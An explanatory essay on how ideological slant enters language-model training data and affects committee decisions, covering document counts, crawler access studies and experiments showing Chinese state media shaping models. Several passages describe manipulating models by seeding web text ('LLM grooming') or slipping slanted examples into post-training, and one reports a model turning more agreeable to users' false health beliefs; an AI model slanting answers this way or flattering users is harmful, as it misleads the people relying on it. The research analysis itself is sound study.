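# Ideological Slant in AI Training Data and Its Effect on Joint Human and AI Decisions

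## What are ideological capture and combined human and AI decisions?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, learn to write from enormous collections of text. Some governments, institutions and communities supply far more of that text than others. Slant is a consistent tilt in text or answers toward one side of a political or ideological dispute, whether or not anything in it is false. A model can pick up slant from its training text and pass it on to the people who consult it. If those people sit on the same board or committee, they may disagree less and catch fewer of each other's mistakes.

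Suppose the seven councillors on a city budget committee must decide whether to hand rubbish collection to a private contractor, and five of them ask the same chatbot about it the evening before they vote.

### How a model learns, and where slant gets in

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training a model. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the piece that came next in the text becomes slightly more probable. By repeating this process over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, facts and habits of argument.

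Under this procedure, the model's predictions depend on how often each continuation appears in the training text. Suppose a hundred passages begin "Private rubbish collection is usually", and eighty continue with "cheaper" and twenty with "less reliable". The prediction that scores best gives the first ending a probability of 80% and the second 20%. An association of waste contractors could produce that ratio without publishing anything false if it published four times as much as the refuse workers' union.

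Pre-training produces a text predictor, which may well answer a question with another question. Post-training turns it into an assistant. People with opinions of their own write example answers and choose the better of two candidate replies, and the developer trains the model toward what they preferred. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, found that a small number of slanted examples at this stage shifted a model's ideology, even on topics unrelated to the examples. They warn that such examples could come from saboteurs or from annotators who don't notice their own bias. Post-training also narrows the range of answers, according to Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, because it suppresses replies that score badly on helpfulness or safety. If opinion in the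 training text splits 80–20, the model could then give something close to a single standard answer.

Developers can still steer a finished model with a system prompt, standing instructions that precede each conversation. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl and colleagues (2024) count system prompts, post-training and the selection of training text among the design choices that can build an ideological view into a model, on purpose or by accident.

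Slant can also enter through retrieval. Many chatbots look up web pages or documents while answering, and the text they find affects only that conversation, not the model's weights. A model with balanced training can still give a councillor a one-sided answer if the top search results came from contractors.

How a developer can fix slant depends on where it came from. To remove slant that came from pre-training, a developer has to change the mix of text and train again at great expense, or try to offset the slant later. Fixing slant from post-training requires different examples and raters. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes and drop a bad site from a search tool the same day, but neither step changes what the model has already learned. Outsiders often can't tell which of these sources produced a given answer. UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say by shaping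 the web* stresses that companies have not made many details of their training public.

### What "capture" means

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. In *What is Ideological Capture and How Do We Measure It?*, Short, Hill and Brown (2025) examine a kind that does not require lobbying, in which experts define the goals and values that regulators may consider. Their case is American antitrust law and its consumer welfare standard, which judges business conduct by its effect on consumers. They surveyed the public and antitrust lawyers and, according to ProMarket's *Capture*, concluded that the standard marginalises things the public cares about, such as layoffs and corporate lobbying power. The term "ideological capture" is also used as a political accusation. ProMarket gave the title "Ideological Capture" to an excerpt from Mehrsa Baradaran's *The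 Quiet Coup*, which attacks neoliberalism from the left.

In AI, ideological capture of training data means that one actor, institution or community accounts for so much of the training text on a subject that its view dominates, whether or not anyone intended this. Captured text doesn't guarantee a slanted model, since post-training may correct for it, and a developer can also slant a model trained on diverse text. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use a related term, "normative capture", for what happens when a government buys an AI system and gets the developer's values as defaults that it lacks the skill or the mandate to change.

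Ideological capture can happen without anyone planning it. Most large language models come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism* (2026) reports that their training data comes largely from North America and Europe. Wikipedia has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its articles reflect the biases of its volunteer editors and their sources, as Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia* points out.

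An institution can also dominate a subject through its ordinary business. A government that scripts its newspapers usually wants to influence its own citizens, but foreign AI companies collect the same articles from the web. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a commentary by Waight, Yang and colleagues on their study in the journal *Nature*, notes that training data "does not just fall from the sky". Their co-author Margaret Roberts, a political scientist, told UC San Diego that the findings are not evidence that governments control their media with chatbots in mind, but that powerful actors now have a new reason to think strategically about what they publish. Acting on that reason would be seeding, also called "LLM grooming", which means publishing text in order to have AI models learn or retrieve it.

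The three histories may give the councillors the same answer on the screen, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to fix it. A developer can block the sites of whoever did the seeding, but there is no culprit behind an imbalance in who writes online.

Accusations come from both political sides. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of July 2025, objects to "diversity, equity, and inclusion" in AI models and restricts which models federal agencies may buy. Its complaint is close to ideological capture, though it doesn't use that phrase. In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, a report for the conservative-leaning Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2024) measured the sentiment around 1,628 politically charged terms in Wikipedia, which developers routinely use for training, and found more negative sentiment attached to right-leaning terms than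 to left-leaning ones.

Critics on the left describe the opposite tilt. PSG Consulting's *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026) announced a report on what it calls the largest single source of training data, and Pressing Issues' *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI* repeated that report's claim that models learn disproportionately from right-leaning sources with low factual standards. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) argues that the executive order itself would make companies conform to the administration's ideology. These accusations don't strictly contradict each other, because Wikipedia and the open web are different bodies of text and may lean in different directions.

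### Slant and error

Under the executive order, agencies may buy only models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" on factual matters and "ideological neutrality". The distinction is useful whatever one thinks of the order's politics, because a model can meet one principle and fail the other.

The councillors face both kinds of question. They ask whether cities that hired contractors spent less over the next five years, which is a factual question. The evidence may be messy, but there is an answer, and someone can check the chatbot's estimate against it. They also ask whether a given saving justifies giving up direct control of the service, which is a question of values that no record can settle. An answer to that question can still be one-sided, if it leaves out considerations that matter to many residents, or unrepresentative, if it matches the views of only a small part of the city.

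An answer can only be called unrepresentative relative to a baseline, and people can disagree about which baseline to use. The city's residents, the whole country and the community of experts would each provide a different one. Short and colleagues built their study on the gap between experts and the public. Buyl and colleagues compared the ideological positions of different models but declined to judge which were more neutral. That seems safer, because researchers can show that two models differ without agreeing on where the centre lies.

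Correlated error is the tendency of several judges to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. In the strict sense, it requires a right answer. If the true saving is $1 million a year and five councillors all estimate about $2 million, their errors correlate. If the same five all think the saving outweighs the loss of control, they agree, perhaps because of the chatbot, but there is no right answer against which to measure an error. Studies of shared mistakes therefore apply directly to the factual half of a political decision and only by analogy to the half that is a value judgment.

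In practice, slant often leads to error. If a chatbot accurately cites five cities where contractors saved money but omits four where costs rose, a councillor will overestimate the savings, and checking each sentence won't reveal the problem.

Fact-checking the training text does not guarantee a balanced model either. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further training on questions and answers about economics that leaned right or left but were factually defensible and passed content moderation. The model's answers shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, stayed within one percentage point, so an ordinary test of ability would not have revealed the shift. In a related experiment, further training on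 narrow, respectable-looking food-safety material made a model more likely to agree with users who voiced false health beliefs.

### How people and AI decide together

A combined decision system is a group whose judgment draws on both people and AI. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, describe a range of roles for AI in such groups, from assistive tool to participating member. They also distinguish two ways a group can outperform its members. In the "wisdom of crowds", many people judge independently and someone combines the results, often by averaging. In collective intelligence more broadly, members interact and adapt to one another. A budget committee relies on both, because councillors form views at home before they argue and vote. AI can be used at any of these steps.

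In the simplest arrangement, AI advises each member of a group and people keep the final say, at least formally. *A Brief Example of the Problem With Wikipedia and LLMs*, from the journalist's newsletter Silent Lunch, says that users who disagree on the social network X often reply with "@Grok is this true?", and that the chatbot's answer tends to end the argument. Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, is also entering government. Nextgov's *The Pentagon’s ‘woke AI’ problem* (2026) reported that its integration at the US Defense Department was going ahead despite concerns across agencies about its reliability.

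It is rarer for an AI to be a voting member. In *First in the Region* (2025), Samruk-Kazyna, a holding company owned by the government of Kazakhstan, announced a "digital independent member" of its board with voting rights. The system, SKAI, runs on a Kazakh language model called Alem LLM. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as one of eight members, but not as one of the four independent directors. SKAI attended its first meeting before the end of 2025. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) describes SKAI reporting a 75% rise in Samruk-Kazyna's support for domestic producers, but doesn't mention SKAI casting a vote.

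The fund loaded SKAI with all the board's documents since 2008. Much of SKAI's source material is therefore the board's own paperwork, whereas an outside director brings experience that the others lack. If earlier boards shared a blind spot, SKAI might well repeat it, and its vote would then look like independent support. This is conjecture based on SKAI's design, as nobody has published a test of its judgment. Mondaq's *AI joins Samruk-Kazyna's board of directors* discusses a more immediate worry raised by lawyers, that SKAI's seat could expose the board's decisions to challenge in court.

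AI can also screen or judge material to decide what the group gets to see. Employers do this when they use software from companies such as Workday to sort job applications before a recruiter reads them. Public agencies could do the same with letters and comments from citizens, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that a biased filter would dampen some voices and amplify others. The people who make the final decision may then deliberate carefully over a biased selection.

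Software that acts as a summariser or moderator reports to a group what its members think. In 2015 vTaiwan, a public consultation process in Taiwan, used a platform called Polis to find common ground on how to regulate the taxi service Uber. Participants voted on short statements from other participants, and Polis used statistics on the votes to group people who voted alike and identify statements with support across the groups. A language model that writes the summary in its own words can slant it more, through which opinions it includes and how it phrases them.

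### From text to decision, and back to text

Four steps must occur for slant in training text to harm a group's decision and then return to the supply of text. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, so strong evidence for one step doesn't show that the next one occurs.

Slant passes from text to model when the contractors' association publishes more than the union and a model is trained on that material. The model then tends to mention lower cost first when it describes private collection. Post-training may weaken or strengthen this tendency, and how far current models lean has to be measured.

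Slant passes from the model to a person or to an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks such as searching or drafting with little supervision. A councillor asks about the contract and reads three paragraphs on savings and one line on jobs. This can matter even if the councillor doesn't change sides. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point to decades of media research that found modest effects from direct persuasion, but more influence from news coverage over which issues people thought about and how they understood the problem. A councillor who asks an agent to prepare the whole briefing may never see what it left out. But a councillor who spent ten years running a depot may read the same answer about the contract and dismiss it.

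The number of users matters when individual judgments feed into a group decision. If the seven councillors had formed their estimates separately, some would probably have guessed too high and others too low, and their errors would partly have cancelled out. Five who consulted the same chatbot bring the same error, which looks like five people confirming one another. They may not know that they share a source, though a chair who asked each member where a figure came from would quickly expose the overlap. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues observe that rival newspapers can publicly attack a misleading article, whereas chatbot conversations are private, so users have no common place to contest the chatbot's framing.

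In the last step, the group's decision can become training text. The committee publishes its reasons, perhaps in a report that a clerk drafted with the same chatbot, and other cities cite it when their own contracts come up. AI companies collecting text for their next model may then find several official documents that favour contractors and can all be traced to one chatbot answer. AI-generated text can also enter the pool on a far larger scale. *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again* (McGrady, 2025) describes Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI generates with AI, which went live on 27 October 2025 as an ideological rival to Wikipedia. Whether such text changes later models depends on how much of it developers collect and whether they filter it out.

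## How slanted is training text, and do models inherit the slant?

OpenAI and Anthropic disclose little about their training text, so researchers mostly study open models, whose developers publish theirs. The English collections they have examined contain more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, and the models trained on them mostly lean left too. It is much harder to show that the text caused the models' lean.

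### Counting left and right documents

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, made the most detailed count of political content. They chose three model families that share little training text. Pythia was trained on The Pile, Falcon2 on RefinedWeb, and OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, on Dolma3 and then on the more heavily filtered Dolmino3. The institute also publishes OLMo's post-training data, both the example answers and the preference pairs.

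Some of these collections are many terabytes in size, so Ceron and colleagues drew random samples. They used reservoir sampling, which passes through a collection once and gives every document the same chance of selection. In an earlier version of the study, which covered OLMo 2, they doubled one sample from 100,000 to 200,000 documents to see whether the results changed. The left-leaning share rose from 4.1% to 4.3% and the right-leaning share from 1.5% to 1.6%, so sampling error is not a serious concern.

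Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. They were instructed to weigh its wording, the positions it supports and what it leaves out. If only one model labelled a document neutral, it got the other model's label. If one labelled it left and the other right, it got Gemma's label.

By this count, about 5.4% of pre-training documents take a side, compared with about 2.5% of post-training documents. Dolma3 has 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and The Pile has 2.55. The post-training data contains less politics but leans further left, with a left-to-right ratio of about 6.3 in the example answers and 4.5 in the preference pairs. The exact figures warrant some caution, because the earlier version, which used a different labelling model and OLMo 2's data, found a ratio of about 12 in the example answers.

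Ceron and colleagues tested the labelling on American news articles that human experts had already rated. Used by itself, Qwen recognised 73% of the right-leaning articles but 51% of the left-leaning ones, and Gemma had a similar gap. If Qwen missed documents at the same rates on the open web, a true left-to-right ratio of 2.5 to 1 would be measured as about 1.7 to 1. Combining the two models should recover some of the missed documents, but the published ratios may still understate how much left-leaning text outnumbers right-leaning text.

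Mistakes on neutral text could distort the ratio in either direction. Qwen labelled about one in ten neutral news articles as left or right. Its error rate must be lower across the whole web, since a rate that high would produce more political documents than the two models found. But nearly 95% of pre-training documents are neutral, so if the models mislabelled even 1% of those, the mistakes would make up more than a sixth of the documents counted as political. These mistakes may lean left, because the instructions list "estate tax", the tax's ordinary legal name, as a left-leaning term and "death tax" as its right-leaning counterpart. The models could therefore label a neutral guide to inheritance law as slightly left-leaning.

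The scale is also coarse. The instructions define left by Democratic and progressive views and right by Republican and conservative ones. An essay that argues for both open borders and lower taxes has no obvious place on it. An essay that argues for centrist positions counts as neutral, as does text with no political content, such as a recipe.

Ceron and colleagues also counted documents by publisher, a check that relies less on language models. They matched web addresses against 94 of the most visited American news outlets of 2019. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of Dolma3's documents and right-leaning outlets 0.20%, a ratio of more than five to one. However, the list contains 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, so the left's lead per outlet is only about 1.5 to 1. An outlet also counted as left-leaning if raters had marked more of its articles left than right, even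 if they had found most of its articles neutral. The check therefore supports the direction of the imbalance but is weak evidence of its size.

Counting documents also misses differences in who wrote them. In the OLMo 2 data, blogs supplied much of the political text on both sides, but left-leaning documents came more often from established news organisations, above all *The Guardian* and HuffPost, while right-leaning documents came more often from blogs and online communities such as FreeRepublic. In the more heavily filtered collection, right-leaning sources included Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research. This mix may expose a model to conservative positions mainly in their less professional or more extreme forms, and adding more documents of the same kind wouldn't fix that.

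The imbalance varies by subject. *From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 15 political topics in C4, a web collection that Google used for several models. It found strong progressive leanings on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but a relatively even balance on economic topics. In RefinedWeb, however, Ceron and colleagues found 1,153 documents that opposed free markets, deregulation and privatisation, and only 397 that supported them. A model that absorbed this slant would, if anything, make the councillors warier of a private rubbish contractor. The two studies used different collections and labelling methods, so the evidence for a left lean is stronger on social questions than on economics.

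### Why another study points to the right

*AI Large Language Model Training: The Potential Risks of Ideological Skewing* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the open web available for training is skewed toward conservative and unreliable material. Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm in Washington, did the research. According to Pressing Issues, PSG Consulting commissioned it. PSG released the report jointly with Innovating for the Public Good, a group founded by PSG's president, the campaign strategist Page Gardner. These are political consultants with a cause, which is a reason to look closely at what they measured but not to dismiss it.

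Dewey Square examined which of 27 AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, could access 153 American news and political sites. It took the sites' political and reliability ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent rating organisation. Far-right sites were nearly 80% accessible, compared with less than 40% for centre-left sites. Sites rated "very low" for factual accuracy were about 90% accessible, compared with less than half for highly factual ones. The median centre-left outlet blocked all seven of the most important crawlers, while the median conservative outlet blocked none.

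These figures describe permission to collect text, while Ceron and colleagues counted text that developers had already collected. One side's sites can easily be more open to crawlers yet supply less text. Suppose ten centre-left newspapers have 10,000 articles each and ten far-right sites have 1,000 each. If four of the newspapers and eight of the far-right sites admit a crawler, the far-right sites are twice as accessible, but the crawler collects 40,000 centre-left articles and only 8,000 far-right ones.

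A developer that starts collecting training text today may also well end up with a different mix of sources than earlier developers did. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, traced the use of robots.txt, a file in which a website states which crawlers it admits. The share of reputable news sites that refused at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. The Pile and RefinedWeb both predate that period, so their creators could gather many articles that a crawler would now have to skip.

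Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues support Dewey Square most clearly on reliability. Across about 4,000 sites, they found that 60.0% of reputable sites with a robots.txt file refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. But they grouped sites by reliability rather than party, and counted both centre-left and centre-right outlets as reputable. Like Dewey Square, they used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, so any mistakes in those ratings would affect both studies.

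The political half of Dewey Square's finding has notable exceptions. Press Gazette reported on how the 50 biggest news sites treated 11 AI crawlers. The right-leaning *New York Post*, *Daily Mail* and *Telegraph* blocked every crawler, as did the BBC and *The New York Times*. Fox News allowed them all, but so did *The Independent* and Politico. *The Telegraph*'s search director gave a commercial reason for blocking, saying that publishers get almost nothing in return for their articles.

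A site's crawling permissions don't determine what text a company uses, because compliance with robots.txt is voluntary and companies can also buy access. PSG Consulting counts about a dozen major licensing deals, covering more than 50 publications across the political spectrum. It argues that these deals don't correct the imbalance, since conservative text often arrives through both open crawling and licences. This argument may be right, but nobody outside the companies can test it.

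Whether a set of news websites leans left or right can depend on how the sites are counted. Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, studied 8,082 news and media domains, of which about 40% sit right of centre and 31% left of centre. The set leans right if every domain counts equally, but weighting domains by their visits from ordinary search engines moves the average slightly left of centre, to −0.43 on a scale from −10 to +10, because large centrist and centre-left outlets draw so many readers.

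Zhou and colleagues then tracked the sites that blocked the crawlers AI services use for retrieval. These sites were mostly centrist or centre-left and highly factual, so the pool still open to ChatGPT shifted to the right. Yet the visits ChatGPT sent to news sites in 2025 had an average slant score of −0.48, a little to the left of ordinary search. The study excluded crawlers that collect training text, so it can't show what models learn, but the same kind of gap between available and used text could exist in training.

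Document counts are better evidence than Dewey Square's figures about the open collections used to train existing research models, and by those counts the collections lean left. Dewey Square's figures are more useful as a warning about future collections, especially their reliability.

### Do models take the same positions as their text?

Ceron and colleagues compared the text with the models on eight policy issues, including migration, the welfare state, environmental protection, and law and order. They used a language model to judge whether each political document supported or opposed each issue, and they tested the models on 239 policy statements. Because a model may agree with a statement but reject a paraphrase of it, they presented each statement in many wordings and sampled the answers repeatedly.

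Each model and each collection of text received eight scores, one per issue. The Pearson correlation, written *r*, measures how closely the two sets of scores move together. It is 1 if they lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation. The average correlation across seven pairings of a model with its text was 0.88.

| Model | Training text | *r* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
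| OLMo 3 before post-training | Dolma3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 before post-training | Dolmino3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 after example answers | Example answers | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after preference training | Preference pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Final OLMo 3 | Preference pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

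Ceron and colleagues describe most of these intervals as tight, which seems too favorable because each correlation is calculated from eight points, one for each issue. The 239 statements make each point more precise but don't increase the number of points.

The standard way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for a correlation *r* is to convert it into *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)], which has a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* points. With *r* = 0.88 and *n* = 8, *z* is about 1.38 and the standard error is about 0.45. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range for *z* of 0.50 to 2.25, which converts back to correlations from 0.46 to 0.98. The true correlation could be moderate or almost perfect, and for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, it could even be zero. Averaging the seven pairings doesn't remove this uncertainty, because they reuse the same eight issues and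 five of them involve OLMo 3.

The choice of issues creates a bigger problem. Support is the left-wing position on four of them, such as the welfare state, and the right-wing position on the other four, such as restrictive migration policy. If a collection and a model both lean left, both will score high on the first four and low on the rest, which is enough to produce a strong correlation.

A hypothetical model that leaned left equally on all eight issues, whatever its training text contained, would have a correlation of about 0.91 with RefinedWeb. Falcon2, which was trained on RefinedWeb, has a correlation of 0.88. The published correlations therefore add little to the observation that both the text and the models lean left. Law and order hints at a closer match, because most of the collections have their weakest stance on it and the models' answers are also weakest there, but it is only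 one issue.

The stances in the four pre-training collections correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model that resembles one will resemble them all. This makes it hard to tell whether each model followed the collection it was trained on.

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, ran into the same difficulty with a different test. They asked eight models whether they agreed with the rulings in 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. They also searched five training collections for documents about each case and used a language model to score how strongly each document supported the ruling. For two versions of an earlier OLMo model, the models' answers correlated at 0.57 and 0.63 with the support found in Dolma, their own training text. With only 32 cases, the confidence interval around 0.63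 runs from roughly 0.36 to 0.80. The correlation is lower than 0.88 but less fragile.

However, a model's resemblance to a body of text doesn't show where its opinions came from, since most of the models also correlated with collections they had not been trained on. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, matched none of the English collections tested, perhaps because so much of its training text was in other languages. Llama 3 70B correlated with its approximate training text at 0.53 and with the opinions of Democratic survey respondents at 0.48, a difference Xu and colleagues could not distinguish from chance.

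OLMo 3's developers released the model at several stages, so researchers can test whether its lean predates post-training. Ceron and colleagues found that before post-training the model already leaned the same way on the issues, though more weakly, partly because a model at this stage is bad at following questions. So post-training can't be the only source of OLMo 3's lean.

Post-training may have strengthened the slant in OLMo 3. On five of the eight issues, the example answers used in post-training take a significantly stronger stance than the pre-training text does. The correlation rises from 0.91 to 0.96 after the model learns from these answers, but with only eight points the intervals overlap almost completely, so the rise could be noise. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models and their post-training data. OLMo 3 was the only model family in Ceron and colleagues'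 study with data for all its training stages, so the result may not hold for other models.

### Changing the text

A convincing test would train two models from scratch on collections that differ only in their political mix, then give both the same post-training. Apart from some randomness in training, any difference in their answers would have to come from the text. The test would also show the size of the effect, such as how much a model's answers shift when the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents falls from 2:1 to 1:1. Xu and colleagues point out that such experiments are very expensive and that researchers have usually given existing models extra training instead.

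In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pre-training of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six partisan collections of text, one collection at a time. They then measured the models' positions on the political compass, a questionnaire with an economic axis and a social one. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest reported shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis, where lower numbers are more liberal. Because the researchers varied the training text, these shifts are evidence that its slant affects the model's slant, not just that the two resemble each other.

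Feng and colleagues also split their collections at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump took office. Models that continued training on the later text ended up further from the political centre, which suggests that a model can pick up growing polarisation as well as a lean to one side.

Most of the shifts were small, though. Feng and colleagues suspected that the added collections were too small, or the extra training too short, to overcome what the models had learned before. Both models are tiny and old by current standards, and neither had any post-training. Newer experiments using other methods also found that training data can shift a model. A study by You and colleagues reports that further training on web text can carry the text's bias into a model's answers. The economics experiment by Graham and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1, a far larger commercial model, with a comparatively narrow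 set of examples.

The shifts are small, so later adding text from the other side may only slightly reduce the slant a model has from its first round of pre-training.

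## Can state control of the media shape foreign companies' models?

Some governments can script the news and silence their critics. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that this control already affects the answers of ChatGPT and Claude, although these governments have no authority over the American companies that make the models. In American politics, neither side can stop the other from publishing, so even a lopsided English training collection contains plenty of text from both.

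Waight and colleagues base their argument on six studies. They accept that each has other possible explanations, but they think state control best explains all six together. That reasoning works only if no other explanation fits equally well. The most serious alternative is that people who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, regardless of what the government tells newspapers to print.

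Five of the studies concern China, where earlier research had traced newspaper articles back to government scripts. Waight and colleagues use the term "state-coordinated media" for text that the state scripted or curated. They avoid the word "propaganda" because people sometimes use it to attack media they oppose.

### State text in the training data

For the first study, Waight and colleagues built two collections of state-coordinated text. One holds about 531,000 articles that party and commercial newspapers appear to have printed on central government orders between 2012 and 2022. The other holds about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political doctrine. They then searched for the same wording in the roughly 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset of web pages.

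The search compared the five-word sequences in each pair of documents. For example, two documents that each contain 500 different sequences and share 100 of them have a similarity of 100/500, or 0.2, which was the cutoff for a match. Two research assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs contained text copied from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did.

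About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Pages about football and the weather matched at roughly the same rate, perhaps because many web pages combine unrelated items. The rate was higher among documents that mention Chinese leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.3% to 24% depending on the keyword.

Waight and colleagues also report that documents that match state text outnumber those from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That ratio compares pages anywhere on the web that share a passage with state text to pages on Wikipedia's own site only. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, a fairer comparison, the gap was still large, at about 12 to 1.

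Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked every official outlet would still collect most of this text. The ten sites with the most matches include a biotech company's site, a machinery manufacturer's site and a site for reading novels. According to UC San Diego, so many newspapers, apps and ordinary websites repeat the state's phrasing that it no longer stands out as official.

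A document can share wording with state text without agreeing with it. Most matching documents reproduce only passages of state text, and a critic who quoted a speech at length could also match. Chinese officials also use fixed formulas for meetings and policies, which other writers may repeat out of habit. CulturaX may also differ from the collections that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

Outsiders can't search those companies' training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. Models can reproduce some of their training text word for word, especially text that occurred many times. Waight and colleagues selected 1,000 phrases, each 20 words long, that best distinguish state-coordinated text from other Chinese web pages. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase and compared each model's continuation with the real ending. A phrase counted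 as memorised if the number of character changes needed to turn one into the other was less than 40% of the longer one's length. By this standard, the models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. A stricter limit of 20% roughly halved the rates.

A model might also complete a phrase correctly because the phrase has only one natural ending. To check this, Waight and colleagues looked up how each opening continued in a sample of about 9.5 million Chinese web documents. They then calculated the entropy of its endings, *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of cases with ending *i*. Entropy is zero if an opening always has the same ending. That was true of 44% of a comparison set of common web phrases, many of them legal disclaimers, but of only 6% of the state phrases. The state phrases were harder to guess, yet the models generally completed them correctly at least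 as often as the comparison phrases.

Slogans spread widely, so a model could have learned them from a blog. A tougher test used random three-sentence passages from 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The models reproduced only 37 different passages. Four of the five models could continue a report of Xi's message of condolence to Vladimir Putin after an airliner caught fire at a Moscow airport. These matches are hard to explain unless the official text, or a copy of it, was in the training data. The results don't show whether the text changed the models' opinions.

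### Training a model on scripted news

In the third study, Waight and colleagues changed the training text and measured the effect, much as Feng and colleagues had done with partisan English text. They continued the pre-training of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, and made three versions:

- The first learned from scripted news.
- The second learned from unscripted articles in Chinese newspapers, which they matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. The state controls these newspapers too, so the comparison helps to isolate the effect of the script.
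- The third learned from ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length, after the researchers had removed pages that resembled state-coordinated text. It shows how far Chinese text in general shifts the model, which makes it a check on the rival explanation.

All three versions then received the same post-training, almost entirely in English, and answered 144 political questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer of a Llama 2 without the extra pre-training. A model trained on only 6,400 examples of scripted news gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time.

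The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. The rival explanation is partly right, since ordinary Chinese web text shifted the model in the same direction, but it doesn't account for the additional effect of scripted news.

The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show how large the difference could be. The original model answered that China is an autocratic country with power concentrated in the central government. The version trained on ordinary web text also answered that China is an autocracy. The version trained on unscripted news answered that it is not, and described its political system as a hybrid. The version trained on scripted news answered that "China is a democratic country" and that its socialist system fully reflects "people's democracy".

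But individual answers don't always follow this order. When asked whether local elections in China are fair, the version with ordinary web text answered that they are and called the electoral system multi-party. The version with unscripted news mentioned that candidates need government approval.

The effect also spread to other languages. Models split text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. Traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong, shares many tokens with the simplified Chinese of the mainland. Japanese shares fewer, and Korean fewer still. If training changes what a model associates with a token, the change can affect answers in every language that uses that token. The spillover from scripted news was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and smaller in Korean. Answers in English also shifted, but less than those in Chinese.

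These results are stronger evidence than the earlier experiments with RoBERTa and GPT-2, because the effect persisted after post-training and appeared again in the newer Llama 3.1. But the experiment provides little evidence of how large the effect is in ChatGPT or Claude. In the first version, the extra training consisted entirely of scripted news, whereas under 2% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX matched state-coordinated text. The scripted news also came last in Llama's training, and later text tends to influence a model's weights more. When Waight and colleagues translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the effect shrank. The 80% figure also measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much.

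### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have also learned from Chinese state media, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated each answer into the other language, so that raters could read both answers in one language without knowing which one had been translated.

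Nine research assistants compared the pairs. For questions about China, an average of 75.3% of them rated the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable. For questions about other countries, the average was 52.8%, close to chance, so GPT-3.5's answers weren't simply more polite in Chinese.

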